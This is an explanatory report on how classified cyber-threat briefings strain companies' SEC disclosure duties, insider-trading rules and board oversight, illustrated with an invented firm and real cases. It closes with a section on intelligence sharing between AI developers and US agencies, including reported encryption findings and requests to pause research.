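The lawyer could still get the decision wrong. Without knowing that an intelligence service is involved, she might see 40 opened mailboxes and no missing money, and conclude that the incident was too minor to report. The engineer could point out that the mailboxes contain unreleased designs, which he knows from his ordinary work. He could also recommend hiring a security firm to assess the damage. If she still considered the incident minor, he would have to ask the agency for permission to tell her more.

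The engineer might also see a mistake in her draft. Suppose she wrote that the intruder was probably a criminal looking for bank details. He could not tell her who the intruder really was, but he could truthfully object that nothing in Bramley's records supported the guess, and suggest removing it.

Rule 0-6 requires Bramley to consult the agency before filing if its report would contain anything classified, but the lawyer cannot know there is anything to ask about. Only the engineer could recognize that an innocent sentence in the lawyer's draft matched part of the secret report. The rule also sets no deadline for the agency's answer, while the lawyer has only four business days to file. If the agency said it was still deciding, Bramley could file without the disputed sentence. It would be better for the engineer to ask at the briefing what Bramley may publish if it finds the intruder.

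If Bramley has deleted its login records, none of this may be possible. The lawyer cannot assess an incident she has never heard of, and investors might learn nothing until the agency released a tearline or gave her a one-time read-in. If Bramley's report was late as a result, the penalties could be limited. A company doesn't lose the right to use a simpler form for selling new shares because it filed late under Item 1.05, and the SEC gives companies some protection from fraud claims for failing to file on time. That protection would not cover a false statement in another report.

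### General warnings and hypothetical risks

Many classified briefings contain only a general warning. If the agency had told Bramley's engineer that Country B was planning to attack software companies, Bramley would have had nothing to report under Item 1.05. The rule covers unauthorized events on systems a company owns or uses, so it does not cover plans that an enemy has not acted on.

A general warning matters more for the annual report, where companies describe the main risks to their business. Item 106 of the SEC's rules also requires them to explain how they manage cybersecurity risks and whether those risks, including any from earlier incidents, have materially affected them or are reasonably likely to. A software company can usually describe the threat from foreign governments using public information, without mentioning the briefing. Investors would gain little from learning the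 name of another country that spies on software companies.

News of an actual break-in is different because it can make an ordinary warning misleading. Suppose that Bramley's next annual report contains this sentence:

> If hackers gained access to our email, they could steal our designs and harm our business.

An investor would probably take this to mean that, as far as the company knew, nobody had broken in. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, over reports that presented security problems as a future risk after Google had found a flaw exposing users' data. In October 2024 the SEC fined the technology company Unisys $4 million for describing its cybersecurity risks as hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions. Two SEC commissioners objected to this and three related cases. They thought the SEC should treat hacked companies as "victims of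 a crime, rather than perpetrators of one," as SIFMA recalled in its letter.

In both cases, the companies had discovered the problems themselves. When only a briefed employee knows about a break-in, it is much less clear whether the company has misled anyone. The sentence certainly becomes misleading once the people who write the annual report receive the analyst's report. Before then, Bramley's best defense would be the exception for employees who owe someone else a duty of secrecy, but relying on it would be unwise.

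Rule 0-6 forbids Bramley to publish the secret, but nothing in it permits Bramley to publish the opposite. If the engineer reviews the draft, he could propose a warning that is true whether or not anyone has broken in:

> Foreign governments try to steal designs from software companies, and their hackers may already have access to our systems.

Any software company could honestly write this, so it reveals no secret. But the engineer should ask the agency before suggesting it, because the change itself might attract attention. He should also refuse to sign an internal form stating that he knows of no break-ins, because the secrecy agreement does not require him to lie. If his refusal would raise suspicion, he needs to arrange with the agency for someone else to handle the form.

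Once Bramley has confirmed the intrusion, "may already have access" is no longer accurate enough. If the intrusion is material, the company must then describe what happened without adding anything from the briefing.

SIFMA complained that companies' Item 106 disclosures had converged on similar descriptions that give investors little information. Because the reports are so alike, a briefed company can more easily use careful, general wording to hide what it knows without standing out, and investors can't tell which companies face a serious threat.

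The company's duties also depend on when it makes a statement. If Bramley said in February that it knew of no successful attacks, the statement was true, because the break-in began in April. The SEC notes that a company may have to correct a statement that was false when made, but that courts disagree about whether it must update one that later events have made misleading. If Bramley repeats the February claim in its next quarterly report, after the analyst's discovery, it is making a new statement and can't defend it on the grounds that the claim was true in February.

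### Who may trade

The engineer should not sell Bramley shares after the briefing. Insider trading law generally prohibits employees from trading their company's shares while they know something material that the public does not. An approved delay does not change this, as the SEC said in its release. The delay also does not let Bramley tell a favored investor in private, because under Regulation FD, a company that gives material information to one investor must generally give it to everyone.

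The engineer should also be careful about trading other companies' shares. Tully's share price might fall when its customers learn that hackers stole its password. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court held that people can commit securities fraud by trading on confidential information entrusted to them, even if they don't work for the company whose shares they trade. The government entrusted the engineer with the tip, so betting against Tully could be a crime as well as a breach of the secrecy agreement.

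If Bramley's finance chief sells shares the day after the briefing without having heard the tip, she has not used inside information. But the sale could look terrible when the company announces the break-in a month later, and she might have to prove that she didn't know. The engineer can't warn her to wait, because saying "I wouldn't sell this week" could reveal that he had heard something serious and lead other people to trade on the hint.

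Bramley could ban all its executives from trading after the briefing, but an unexplained ban would also suggest that something was wrong. Many companies already stop executives from trading in the weeks before announcing results, so a briefing during one of those periods would cause less trouble. Once the analyst has found the break-in, the company can impose a ban and is free to explain why.

Some executives sell shares through plans that set the number and dates in advance, which can protect them if they later learn something important. Directors and officers must certify that they have no material nonpublic information when they adopt such a plan. An officer who adopted a plan in January could usually let it continue after a briefing in June, but could not honestly certify a new plan the day after that briefing.

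### The Nacchio case

Joseph Nacchio, the chief executive of the telephone company Qwest, tried to use classified information to explain his share sales. He sold $100.8 million of Qwest stock in 2001, shortly before its price collapsed, according to Nextgov's *Fight Over Classified-Info Trial Defense* (2007). A jury convicted him in 2007 on 19 counts of insider trading. CBS News put the sales at issue at $52 million and reported that prosecutors accused him of selling because he knew Qwest was struggling to meet its financial targets.

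Nacchio's lawyers argued that he had secret reasons for optimism because he expected Qwest to win valuable classified contracts that would make up for its problems. One discussion took place at a 2001 NSA meeting that he attended with James Payne, who handled Qwest's relations with the government. Nacchio also alleged that the NSA later denied Qwest work because the company had refused to join a surveillance program that he thought was illegal.

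The trial judge let the jury hear only a little of this. According to court papers quoted in ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO*, Nacchio could testify that he and Payne went to the meeting to discuss an NSA computer project called Groundbreaker, and left optimistic about Qwest's revenue from the agency that year. He could not testify about what else happened there. Prosecutors rejected the argument partly because Qwest's government revenue was too small to offset its other problems.

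In March 2008, a three-judge panel of the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a new trial because the trial judge had wrongly excluded an expert witness. But the panel found no error in the exclusion of the classified information (Tenth Circuit, 2008). Technology Liberation Front's *So Much for Relying on Valleywag* (2008) pointed this out when a gossip site reported the opposite.

The panel reasoned that the secret contracts would not have helped Nacchio even if everything he said about them was true. In a passage quoted by the legal blog Wash Park Prophet (2008), the panel said that an insider who holds material information he can't disclose must not trade. Someone who weighs secret good news against secret bad news and then trades "has violated the law in two respects, not none," the judges wrote, as quoted in Truth on the Market's *Some Thoughts on the Nacchio Decision and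 Insider Trading* (2008).

An example shows why some people found this hard to accept. Suppose a share trades at $40. Disclosing only the secret bad news would lower the price to $30, but disclosing the secret contracts as well would raise it to $45. An executive who sells at $40 has not cheated the buyer, who gets a share worth $45. If insider trading is wrong because it lets insiders profit from what others don't know, this sale seems harmless, and *Technology Liberation Front* disagreed with the court's analysis.

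The court's rule still has practical advantages. A jury would find it very hard to value secret contracts, especially unsigned ones, and an executive could easily exaggerate them afterward. Nacchio could also have obeyed the law without revealing anything, simply by keeping his shares.

The full court reheard the case and affirmed the conviction in February 2009 (FindLaw, *US v. Nacchio*, 2009). It decided that the trial judge had been right to exclude the expert after all. The rehearing focused on that witness, so the panel's earlier opinion remains the main judicial discussion of the classified defense. The Supreme Court declined to take the case.

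Secrecy caused more difficulty in the SEC's separate civil case against Nacchio and other former Qwest executives. The SEC alleged that Qwest had inflated its revenue by swapping network capacity with other companies, and that it did not need two thirds of the capacity it bought. Nacchio replied that Qwest would have needed the capacity for the classified contracts, according to Light Reading's *SEC Could Shelve Nacchio Case*. If so, the classified contracts would contradict part of the accusation as well as explain his optimism.

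The defendants wanted information about the contracts, but Fierce Network's *Feds fight Nacchio info request* reported that Michael McConnell, then the top US intelligence official, tried to block their requests by calling it a state secret. Light Reading wrote that the SEC might have to drop or narrow its case. So a secrecy claim by one part of the government can make it harder for another to enforce the securities laws. But Polly Atkinson, an SEC lawyer, argued that future contracts were irrelevant because most of the charges concerned Qwest's past results.

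Nacchio's criminal case makes clear that Bramley's engineer must keep his shares if he can't disclose the tip. It is much less helpful on what Bramley must publish. Nacchio could avoid breaking the law by not trading, but a public company has to keep filing reports, and an omission can make them misleading. The courts did not have to decide whether a company counts as knowing what its cleared employees know, or whether shareholders can sue over a break-in that the company was forbidden to mention. Nacchio's secret was also good news about contracts, so the judges had no reason to consider how to warn investors about an attack without exposing an intelligence source.

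### The exception for secret accounts

Another part of securities law allows more secrecy, but only in a company's internal records. The Securities Exchange Act normally requires public companies to keep accurate accounts and have controls that prevent unauthorized payments. Section 13(b)(3) lifts these duties for someone cooperating with a federal agency on a matter of national security.

The agency's head, using authority from the president, must issue a specific written directive that sets out the facts of the case. A directive expires after a year unless the agency renews it in writing. The agency must keep a file of its directives and send the congressional intelligence committees a yearly summary. In 2006 President George W. Bush gave the Director of National Intelligence the power to authorize such directives.

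Suppose an agency secretly paid a company to install equipment in a foreign office. An honest entry in the accounts could reveal the operation to any bookkeeper who read it. A directive would allow the company to hide the payment's purpose in its records without breaking the accounting rules.

The exception in Section 13(b)(3) would not help Bramley. A company that receives a threat briefing does not usually have to falsify its accounts, and the exception does not excuse it from reporting a material cyberattack or allow it to deceive investors. If Bramley spent $3 million on new email security, it could record the expense accurately, as long as the entry did not mention what the engineer had heard.

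## How classification divides a board of directors

Directors oversee a company for its shareholders. They choose the chief executive, approve large spending and can be sued if they neglect serious risks. But at a company with a facility clearance, most directors may be unable to hear a classified warning about such a risk, because the rules require only a few of the company's leaders to hold clearances.

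### Who must hold a clearance

*§ 117.7 Procedures*, in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires the senior manager, the facility security officer and the insider threat official to hold clearances at the same level as the company's own. The senior manager of a corporation is typically its chief executive or president, according to *The Facility Clearance Process* (2024), a briefing from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA).

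The chair of the board also needs a clearance. If the board has no chair, a majority of the directors must be cleared. If directors take turns as chair, the Department of Defense's *M 5220.32 Volume 1* (2018), a manual for the officials who review companies, requires a clearance for every director who could fill the post. The company can still get its facility clearance as soon as the current chair is cleared.

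The company must also list anyone else who owns a majority of it or can influence its management or its classified contracts. The reviewing agency can either require these people to get clearances or allow the board to exclude them from classified information.

A company can lose its facility clearance if someone whose position requires a personal clearance loses it. To keep its facility clearance, the company must immediately remove that person from the position and cut off their access to classified information.

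### How an exclusion resolution works

An exclusion resolution is a board decision that a named director or officer will have no access to the company's classified information. Using wording from the regulation, the board affirms that the person does not need the secrets the company receives, will not get them, and "can be effectively and formally excluded" from them. It also affirms that the person "does not occupy a position that would enable them to adversely affect" the company's policies or practices on classified contracts. The board records the decision and sends the agency a copy. A second version excludes someone only from higher levels of classified information, so a director with a Secret clearance could still attend a Secret briefing.

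Directors whom the board excludes from classified information avoid a long questionnaire and months of waiting. The Defense Department's manual requires the board to exclude foreign directors.

An excluded director still votes on the budget and helps choose the chief executive. The resolution limits only what the director may hear, and it is based on a judgment about classified contracts. A foreign intelligence service that reads the company's ordinary email may have no interest in those contracts. The board may therefore have declared years earlier, without considering hackers, that a director would never need the information that explains this year's security budget.

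A board can also exclude its entire company from access to classified information. If a subsidiary does classified work and its parent does not, the manual generally requires the parent to give up access and let the subsidiary protect the secrets on its own. The head of a small subsidiary may then hold a clearance that the chief executive and every director of its large parent lack.

Suppose that Bramley Software, the invented company whose engineer heard about the stolen email, has nine directors. The chair has a Top Secret clearance, and the board has excluded seven others from access to classified information. The ninth is the chief executive, who joined in May and is waiting for her clearance. eCFR's *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* allows the board to exclude her temporarily if a suitably cleared employee can take over her duties under the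 industrial program. When the engineer hears the tip in June, the chair is the only director who could lawfully hear it too, and only if the agency agreed that the chair needed to know.

### Committees for classified business

Large defense contractors assign oversight of classified work to a committee of directors who hold security clearances. Two of the largest publish their committees' rules, Lockheed Martin in its *Classified Business and Security Committee Charter* (2026) and RTX in its *Special Activities Committee Charter* (2025).

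| | Lockheed Martin | RTX |
|---|---|---|
| Members | At least three independent directors with suitable clearances, including one from the audit committee | Directors who obtain the clearances that the relevant agency requires |
| Meetings | At least two a year | As needed |
| Security work | Networks, data, staff and buildings, and suppliers to the classified business | Cybersecurity of the company's products, and support for the board on the cybersecurity of classified business |
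| Reports to the full board | Every action, at the next board meeting, as far as its classification allows | Reports and recommendations when appropriate |
| Outside advisers | The company pays for advisers the committee employs | The committee hires and dismisses its own, subject to national security requirements |

Both committees also review the finances and risks of classified programs. Lockheed Martin's committee has four members. It can investigate any matter within its remit and must sometimes meet without management. RTX's committee also reviews possible acquisitions involving classified business.

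Lockheed Martin's full board can revise most of the committee's actions. A majority without access to a secret could therefore overturn a decision without hearing the reasons for it, though most directors would probably defer to colleagues who had heard them.

Even committee members may not know everything, because some programs require special access beyond an ordinary clearance. Lockheed Martin requests that access for members when their work requires it, but the charter does not oblige them to keep it continuously. A warning based on a tightly held source might therefore have to wait while the company arranged access.

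A committee like this could help Bramley. If three directors had clearances and the agency agreed, the engineer could tell them why he wanted to replace Tully Support, the help desk supplier whose password the hackers had stolen. The three could question him and look for a cheaper solution before recommending the expense to the full board. The other six would still have to vote without knowing the reason, but they would be relying on fellow directors, who have a duty to the company, and not only on an employee asking for money.

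### Boards at foreign-owned contractors

Foreign-owned contractors sometimes need a more drastic arrangement than a special security agreement, which leaves the foreign owner some seats on the board. If a foreign shipbuilder controlled Calloway Turbines, the invented engine maker, a proxy agreement would require the shipbuilder to give its votes to cleared US citizens approved by the government. They would run Calloway largely without the shipbuilder, which would keep a say in only a few major decisions, such as selling the company. A voting trust works in much the same way, but the owner also transfers legal title to its shares.

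*The Corporate Governance of National Security* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) reports that many of the people who run these companies are former spies, military officers or law enforcement officials. It describes this as strange by the standards of ordinary corporate law, which tries to make managers answer to shareholders. The government instead asks these companies to exclude shareholders, waive the duty of loyalty and hire managers who may have little business experience.

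ISI, a firm that advises defense contractors, says all of these agreements require a permanent government security committee on the board. The facility security officer is the committee's main adviser, and the committee's chair must approve that officer's appointment. According to a DCSA white paper, in addition to their usual duties, the boards must keep classified and other sensitive information from the foreign owner and stop the owner from harming work on classified contracts.

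A proxy board has an advantage when a company receives a threat warning. If all of Calloway's directors held Top Secret clearances, the agency could tell the whole board that hackers had taken the naval drawings, and the directors could vote for the repairs knowing why they mattered. The shipbuilder would pay for them without learning why. This secrecy could be especially useful if the hackers worked for the shipbuilder's own government.

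### What Delaware law expects of directors

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, wherever they operate, so Delaware courts decide much of the law on directors' duties. Suppose Bramley is one of them. Its shareholders could bring a derivative suit, in which they sue the directors on the company's behalf.

Directors' modern duty of oversight comes from Chancellor William Allen's 1996 opinion in *In re Caremark Intern. Inc. Derivative Litigation*. According to *A Director’s Duty of Oversight after Marchand in “Caremark” Case* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022), Allen wrote that directors must satisfy themselves that the company has a reporting system "adequate to assure the board that appropriate information will come to its attention."

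Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this approach ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter*. According to Skadden (2021), directors can be liable if they utterly failed to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it, "thus disabling themselves from being informed" of problems that needed their attention.

These claims are hard to win, but some survive a motion to dismiss. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the same court let a suit proceed against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after contaminated products killed three people. The shareholders had plausibly alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety, the company's most important risk.

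A recent ruling on Boeing was much more favorable to directors. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off one of the company's jets at 15,000 feet because workers had not put back four bolts. Shareholders argued that the board had ignored dozens of warnings about manufacturing. In August 2026 Justice Morgan Zurn dismissed their suit in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. The board had discussed airplane safety at every meeting, and its safety committee had met at least 23 times in about two and a half years.

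*Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, by the law firm partners Yim, Cohen and colleagues, explains when a warning counts under the ruling as a "red flag" that directors must not ignore. The directors must actually have seen the warning, and it must have shown that the company was breaking the law or heading for a disaster. The need to act must also have been so clear that ignoring the warning implied a conscious disregard of duty, not just gross negligence.

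### Warnings the board could not hear

Under settled law, an excluded director who never heard the tip about Bramley's email could not have consciously ignored it. The Boeing ruling strengthens this point, because the court gave little weight to notices from the aviation regulator when shareholders had not shown that the board knew exactly what the notices concerned. Bramley's directors would know even less if they heard only that "a classified matter" existed.

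Shareholders might instead argue that the directors chose to be ignorant, because the board excluded seven of its own members and created no cleared committee. The directors could answer that federal rules expressly allow exclusion and that they received ordinary cybersecurity reports. That answer would probably succeed, since the law requires a good-faith effort rather than a perfect system. It would be weaker if the board received no cybersecurity reports, but then the shareholders would have a good argument without mentioning classified information.

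Slawotsky (2024) proposes extending the duty, arguing that courts could treat risks to US national security as "mission critical" and hold directors liable for failing to monitor them. Even if courts accepted this proposal, they would still have to decide what a director should do about a risk that the government would not describe.

Uncleared directors may also notice hints, such as FBI agents visiting the office in the same week that the chair urges an unexplained security purchase. Yim and colleagues write that in a 2025 case about Regions Bank, the Delaware court accepted that several warnings could together form a red flag even if none did alone. Bramley's shareholders could try the same argument, but the directors would not know from the hints what was wrong or what to do about it.

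### What the cleared directors know

No Delaware court appears to have decided whether a cleared committee's knowledge counts as the whole board's. The Boeing ruling suggests it would not, at least for deciding whether other directors acted in bad faith, because the court asked what those directors had actually seen. Delaware's corporation statute also protects directors who rely in good faith on a committee's reports.

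The rules for derivative suits make matters harder for shareholders. Those who sue without first asking the board to do so must usually show that too many directors are compromised for the board to consider the request fairly. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) explains that the test in the Boeing case was whether more than half of the board faced a substantial likelihood of liability. If only Bramley's chair had heard the tip, the shareholders would be far short of a majority unless the other directors were too close to the chair to judge fairly. Excluding more directors from classified briefings could therefore make a board harder to sue.

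The chair would be in a more difficult position. Secrecy would excuse a director who had heard that spies were reading the engineers' email for not repeating the warning, but probably not for failing to act on it. The chair could support the engineer's budget, press the agency for a tearline (a version cleared for wider release) or ask it to give the chief executive access to the classified information. If the chair did none of these things, shareholders would have a plausible claim against the chair alone.

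Bramley's shareholders might never be able to prove it. The Boeing shareholders used a Delaware law that lets investors inspect company records, then built 95 pages of allegations from reports to the board. Bramley's shareholders would have no right to see notes of a Top Secret briefing, so courts may get few chances to settle these questions.

Disputes over classified business do reach court when the losses become public. Bloomberg Government's *Lockheed CEO Accused of Insider Trading in Investor Lawsuit* (2025) reported that a shareholder filed a derivative suit against Lockheed Martin's executives and directors in September 2025, partly over alleged poor internal controls. The company had announced $1.6 billion in losses that July, including $950 million on a classified aeronautics program. Abrams, head of claims at an insurer of company directors, said that neither investors nor insurers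 could see what the classified programs were.

The suit shows that a board with a cleared committee can still be sued over secret work. However, the case is about contracts rather than hackers, and Delaware's rulings on directors' duties do not bind the court because Lockheed Martin is a Maryland corporation (Lockheed Martin, *Form 8-K*, 2014).

### The engineer asks for money

Suppose Bramley's engineer wants to replace Tully immediately. After the briefing, the engineer arranged for an uncleared analyst to review all suppliers' accounts, but the analyst will not finish for three weeks. Only the chief executive can approve the expense of replacing Tully, and she is still waiting for her clearance. Until it arrives, Bramley's facility security officer is handling her duties on classified matters, but has no authority to sign a contract this large.

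The engineer first ranks all of Bramley's suppliers by how much access they have, so that he has an ordinary reason to name Tully. He checks the wording with the agency and hands the request over on paper, because the hackers may be reading his email:

> I am asking for $1.2 million to replace Tully Support by the end of July. Of our 14 outside suppliers, Tully has the widest access. Its account can reset passwords and open any mailbox, including those of engineers who work on unreleased products. Tully's staff share one password and do not use a second form of identification. Spies and criminals have broken into many companies through their suppliers. Waiting until Tully's contract ends in December would save us $600,000 but leave us exposed until then.

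Everything in the request comes from Bramley's own records or public knowledge. It gives the chief executive enough to answer some questions but not others:

| Her question | What she can judge |
|---|---|
| How much damage could someone do with Tully's account? | A good deal, because her staff can check what the account opens |
| Is $1.2 million a fair price? | Yes, by asking for other bids |
| How likely is it that someone will misuse the account? | Only roughly, from what has happened at other companies |
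| Would a cheaper fix do? | Only partly, because she does not know that hackers have already stolen a password from Tully |
| Can it wait until December? | No, because that depends on whether anyone is already inside |

She might estimate a 4% chance that someone will use the account to steal designs before December, at a cost of $10 million. The expected loss is $400,000, which is less than the $600,000 she would save by waiting. Given what she knows, she would be sensible to refuse, or at least to wait for the analyst's report. But that is the wrong decision, because hackers are already reading the mailboxes. If she had the tip, she would put the chance of theft close to 100% and the expected loss close to $10 million.

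If she asks whether anyone has broken in, the engineer must not say no. He could answer that he can't rule it out and that the review should tell them more, which is true but much weaker than what he knows. He could also ask for something cheaper, such as a second form of identification for every supplier. That would stop anyone from using the stolen password while the analyst finished, and she could easily approve it on the public facts.

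The chief executive could trust him, especially if his past requests had proved sound. But if she approved whatever he called urgent, he could also get money for projects unrelated to any briefing, and she would have no way to check.

Before the next briefing, Bramley's board could set aside an emergency fund for the engineer to spend without a full explanation, up to a fixed limit. The limit would contain the loss from a mistake. If the agency agreed to share the reason for each payment, the cleared chair could review it afterward and tell whether the engineer had used the money properly.

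### The secret program at Yahoo

A case at the internet company Yahoo suggests what can happen when executives keep a government secret from their own security staff. The secret was a surveillance order requiring the company to search its customers' messages, not a threat briefing. Reuters' *Yahoo Has Reportedly Been Spying on Hundreds of Millions of Its Mail* (2016), the main account, relied on two former employees and a third person familiar with the events.

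According to these sources, Yahoo's legal team received a classified directive in 2015 to search incoming email for a particular set of characters. The chief executive, Marissa Mayer, and the top lawyer, Ron Bell, left out the security team and asked the email engineers to write a program that would copy matching messages and store them for officials to retrieve.

The security team found the program in May 2015, within weeks of its installation, and at first thought hackers had broken in. The security chief, Alex Stamos, resigned when he learned that Mayer had approved it. He told his staff that a programming flaw could have let hackers reach the stored emails.

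Yahoo disputed parts of the report and called it "misleading," according to WBUR's *Yahoo Scanned All Users' Incoming Emails For U.S. Government* (2016). It is also unclear whether the order required Mayer to exclude the security team or she chose to. If the sources were right, though, the security team was most likely to notice a dangerous flaw, but because of the secrecy it could not check the program before Yahoo used it and later searched for an intruder who did not exist.

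At Yahoo the executives knew the secret and the security team did not, while at Bramley it is the other way around. But Bramley's engineer could cause similar confusion by quietly installing a program to watch Tully's account. The analyst might mistake it for the hackers' work and spend days removing it. The engineer could avoid this by openly monitoring every supplier's account and telling the analyst about it, which he can do without mentioning the tip.

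## What AI developers and intelligence agencies share today

AI developers hold secrets that foreign governments would like to steal, above all their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Since 2024, officials and developers have proposed that intelligence agencies warn the developers about such theft. President Trump's June 2026 order on AI deals mainly with what the models can do rather than theft. In the exchange that drew the most attention in 2026, the developers briefed the government about weaknesses in encryption.

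### Proposals to warn the developers

President Joe Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024. The White House said at the time that the memorandum made foreign operations against American AI companies a top priority for intelligence collection and directed agencies to give developers timely information about hackers and spies. Trump's June 2026 order neither renews nor cancels the memorandum.

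In March 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked the Trump administration for classified and unclassified channels between the leading AI developers and the intelligence agencies. It also asked for faster security clearances for people in the industry. The classified channels would depend on these clearances, because only cleared employees could use them.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 took up part of the idea by calling for an AI information sharing and analysis center, led by the Department of Homeland Security. The center would be similar to the group that helped arrange the satellite industry's briefing in 2022. It was meant to spread warnings about AI security across critical infrastructure, so its audience would include power companies and banks that use AI as well as AI developers.

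### The June 2026 order

The White House order gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to set up two arrangements with developers. The first is a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." Agencies are to share these assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate."

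That phrase lets the agencies give a developer the full assessment, a tearline or only the decision. Suppose government testers found that a model could break into a type of factory controller through a flaw the NSA was keeping secret. The developer's engineers would want to know about the flaw so they could train the model to refuse requests to exploit it. If the details were classified, only engineers with clearances and a need to know could hear them, and the order doesn't create a way for the developer's engineers to get clearances.

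Under the second arrangement, a voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government can also choose those partners together. The order requires suitable protections for confidentiality and intellectual property when officials handle a model, so here the secrecy rules protect the company's information from government leaks.

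The order states that this part does not authorize a mandatory license or permit for new models. It also gives nobody a right they can enforce in court, so a developer that never received its assessment couldn't sue for it under the order.

A separate clause set up a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators can voluntarily coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. This could help AI developers too, since their own systems run on the same software.

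One of the order's stated aims is to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but it doesn't require any agency to warn developers when foreign hackers are inside their networks. For such warnings, developers would have to rely on programs that already serve other industries, such as the FBI's briefings for victims.

Six AI companies also signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The administration calls advanced AI "super intelligence", and the NSA now lists a Super Intelligence Security Center within the office that offers cybersecurity services to defense contractors.

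### Clearances for serving a government customer

Some employees of AI developers already hold security clearances, but for purposes other than threat briefings. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that researchers with clearances would advise on AI safety when the national laboratories used its models for nuclear security work. That June, Anthropic released models for agencies that handle classified information.

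Such a clearance does not entitle its holder to threat briefings. An OpenAI researcher who advises a nuclear laboratory needs to know about the laboratory's work, but may have no need to know which foreign service is trying to steal OpenAI's model weights. The company's head of security does need to know that, but may not work on any government contract. An agency that wanted to warn the company might find that only employees without clearances could act on its warning.

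Agencies can sometimes avoid the problem by rewriting what they know. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, worked with Anthropic on a filter for dangerous nuclear questions, a project Anthropic described in August 2025. The agency supplied a list of warning signs written so that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see it, and the engineers could build the filter without learning the secrets behind the list.

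Developers have also recruited people who have worked in intelligence agencies. Paul Nakasone, who led the NSA until early 2024, joined OpenAI's board and its safety and security committee that June. He can tell colleagues from experience how a foreign intelligence service might steal a model. But he has no automatic right to see the NSA's current reports, and could not share their contents with directors without security clearances.

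### The encryption findings

Much of the internet depends on encryption methods such as RSA and elliptic curve cryptography, which scramble messages using mathematical problems that nobody is known to be able to solve in a reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer could solve them, so governments have been moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics. In 2026 AI models found weaknesses in some of the older methods without using a quantum computer.

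VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (a Commerce Department office that tests models) that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics relevant to encryption. He wrote that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. He did not name his sources.

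The public first learned of this on Wednesday, December 2, when the NSA (2026) urged the owners of sensitive government systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use." The agency did not name any company or broken method. On Saturday, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, which confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

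The published statements and the anonymous accounts agree on the outline but differ in how much they reveal:

| | Published statements | Anonymous sources |
|---|---|---|
| What the developers found | Weaknesses in the mathematics of some encryption now in use, with no immediate threat to the public | Progress that might let them break encryption with enough computing power |
| When they told the government | "Promptly," with no date | From the summer |
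| What the government asked for | Consultation on "what to disclose and when" | A pause in the research |
| Whether the research stopped | The joint statement does not mention a pause | It stopped at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google |

The last row of the table is based on a Reuters report, published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request. Google's work nearly stopped in November, and one of the two people said Anthropic had been holding back since October. The day before the report, VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied.

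The New York Times gave a slightly different account, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The newspaper dated the request to "recent weeks" and added that the NSA wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. The dates could all be right if the NSA approached the companies at different times or repeated its request.

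Anthropic did publish some cryptography papers during this period. On November 30 it announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on cryptographic standards designed for the quantum era, which independent cryptographers judged impractical (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). The joint statement describes the secret weaknesses as unrelated to those papers, but many people heard about the papers and the weaknesses in the same week and had to work out which the NSA was worried about.

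### A public warning without its reasons

The NSA's announcement worked much like a tearline. In it, the agency told readers to list the encryption their systems depend on, replace the most exposed parts first and buy equipment that can switch encryption methods later. The agency left out everything that would have shown how close an attack was.

Experts therefore had trouble judging the danger. On the day the NSA issued its urgent advice, it also joined CISA and the White House cyber office in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat." Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call for faster upgrades. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply over the following days, and shares in cybersecurity companies rose. By Saturday, one US official had told Caputo and colleagues, "People don't need to hoard food."

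Like an engineer back from a classified briefing, Matthew Prince knew more than he disclosed. He is the chief executive of Cloudflare, which protects and carries traffic for many websites. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his post: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." Prince wrote that the company couldn't yet give all the details, but he advised readers to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected, which was more specific than the NSA's announcement. He may have withheld the rest because of a secrecy agreement, a promise to the developers or his own caution.

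British officials also confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery affecting encryption in use, and they too saw no immediate threat. At least one allied government therefore knew about the discovery before most of the people who needed to replace their encryption did.

### Classification, a request or the companies' choice

The joint statement does not mention classification. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were not publishing their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. They presented these as their own decisions, made in close consultation with the government. According to the anonymous accounts, the NSA requested a pause. Together, the statement and the accounts suggest that the secrecy rested, at least at first, on a request that the companies agreed to.

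Under the law, officials ordinarily can't classify what a company produces for itself. They normally couldn't classify a weakness that Anthropic's researchers found using the company's own model and computers, even after the company told the NSA about it.

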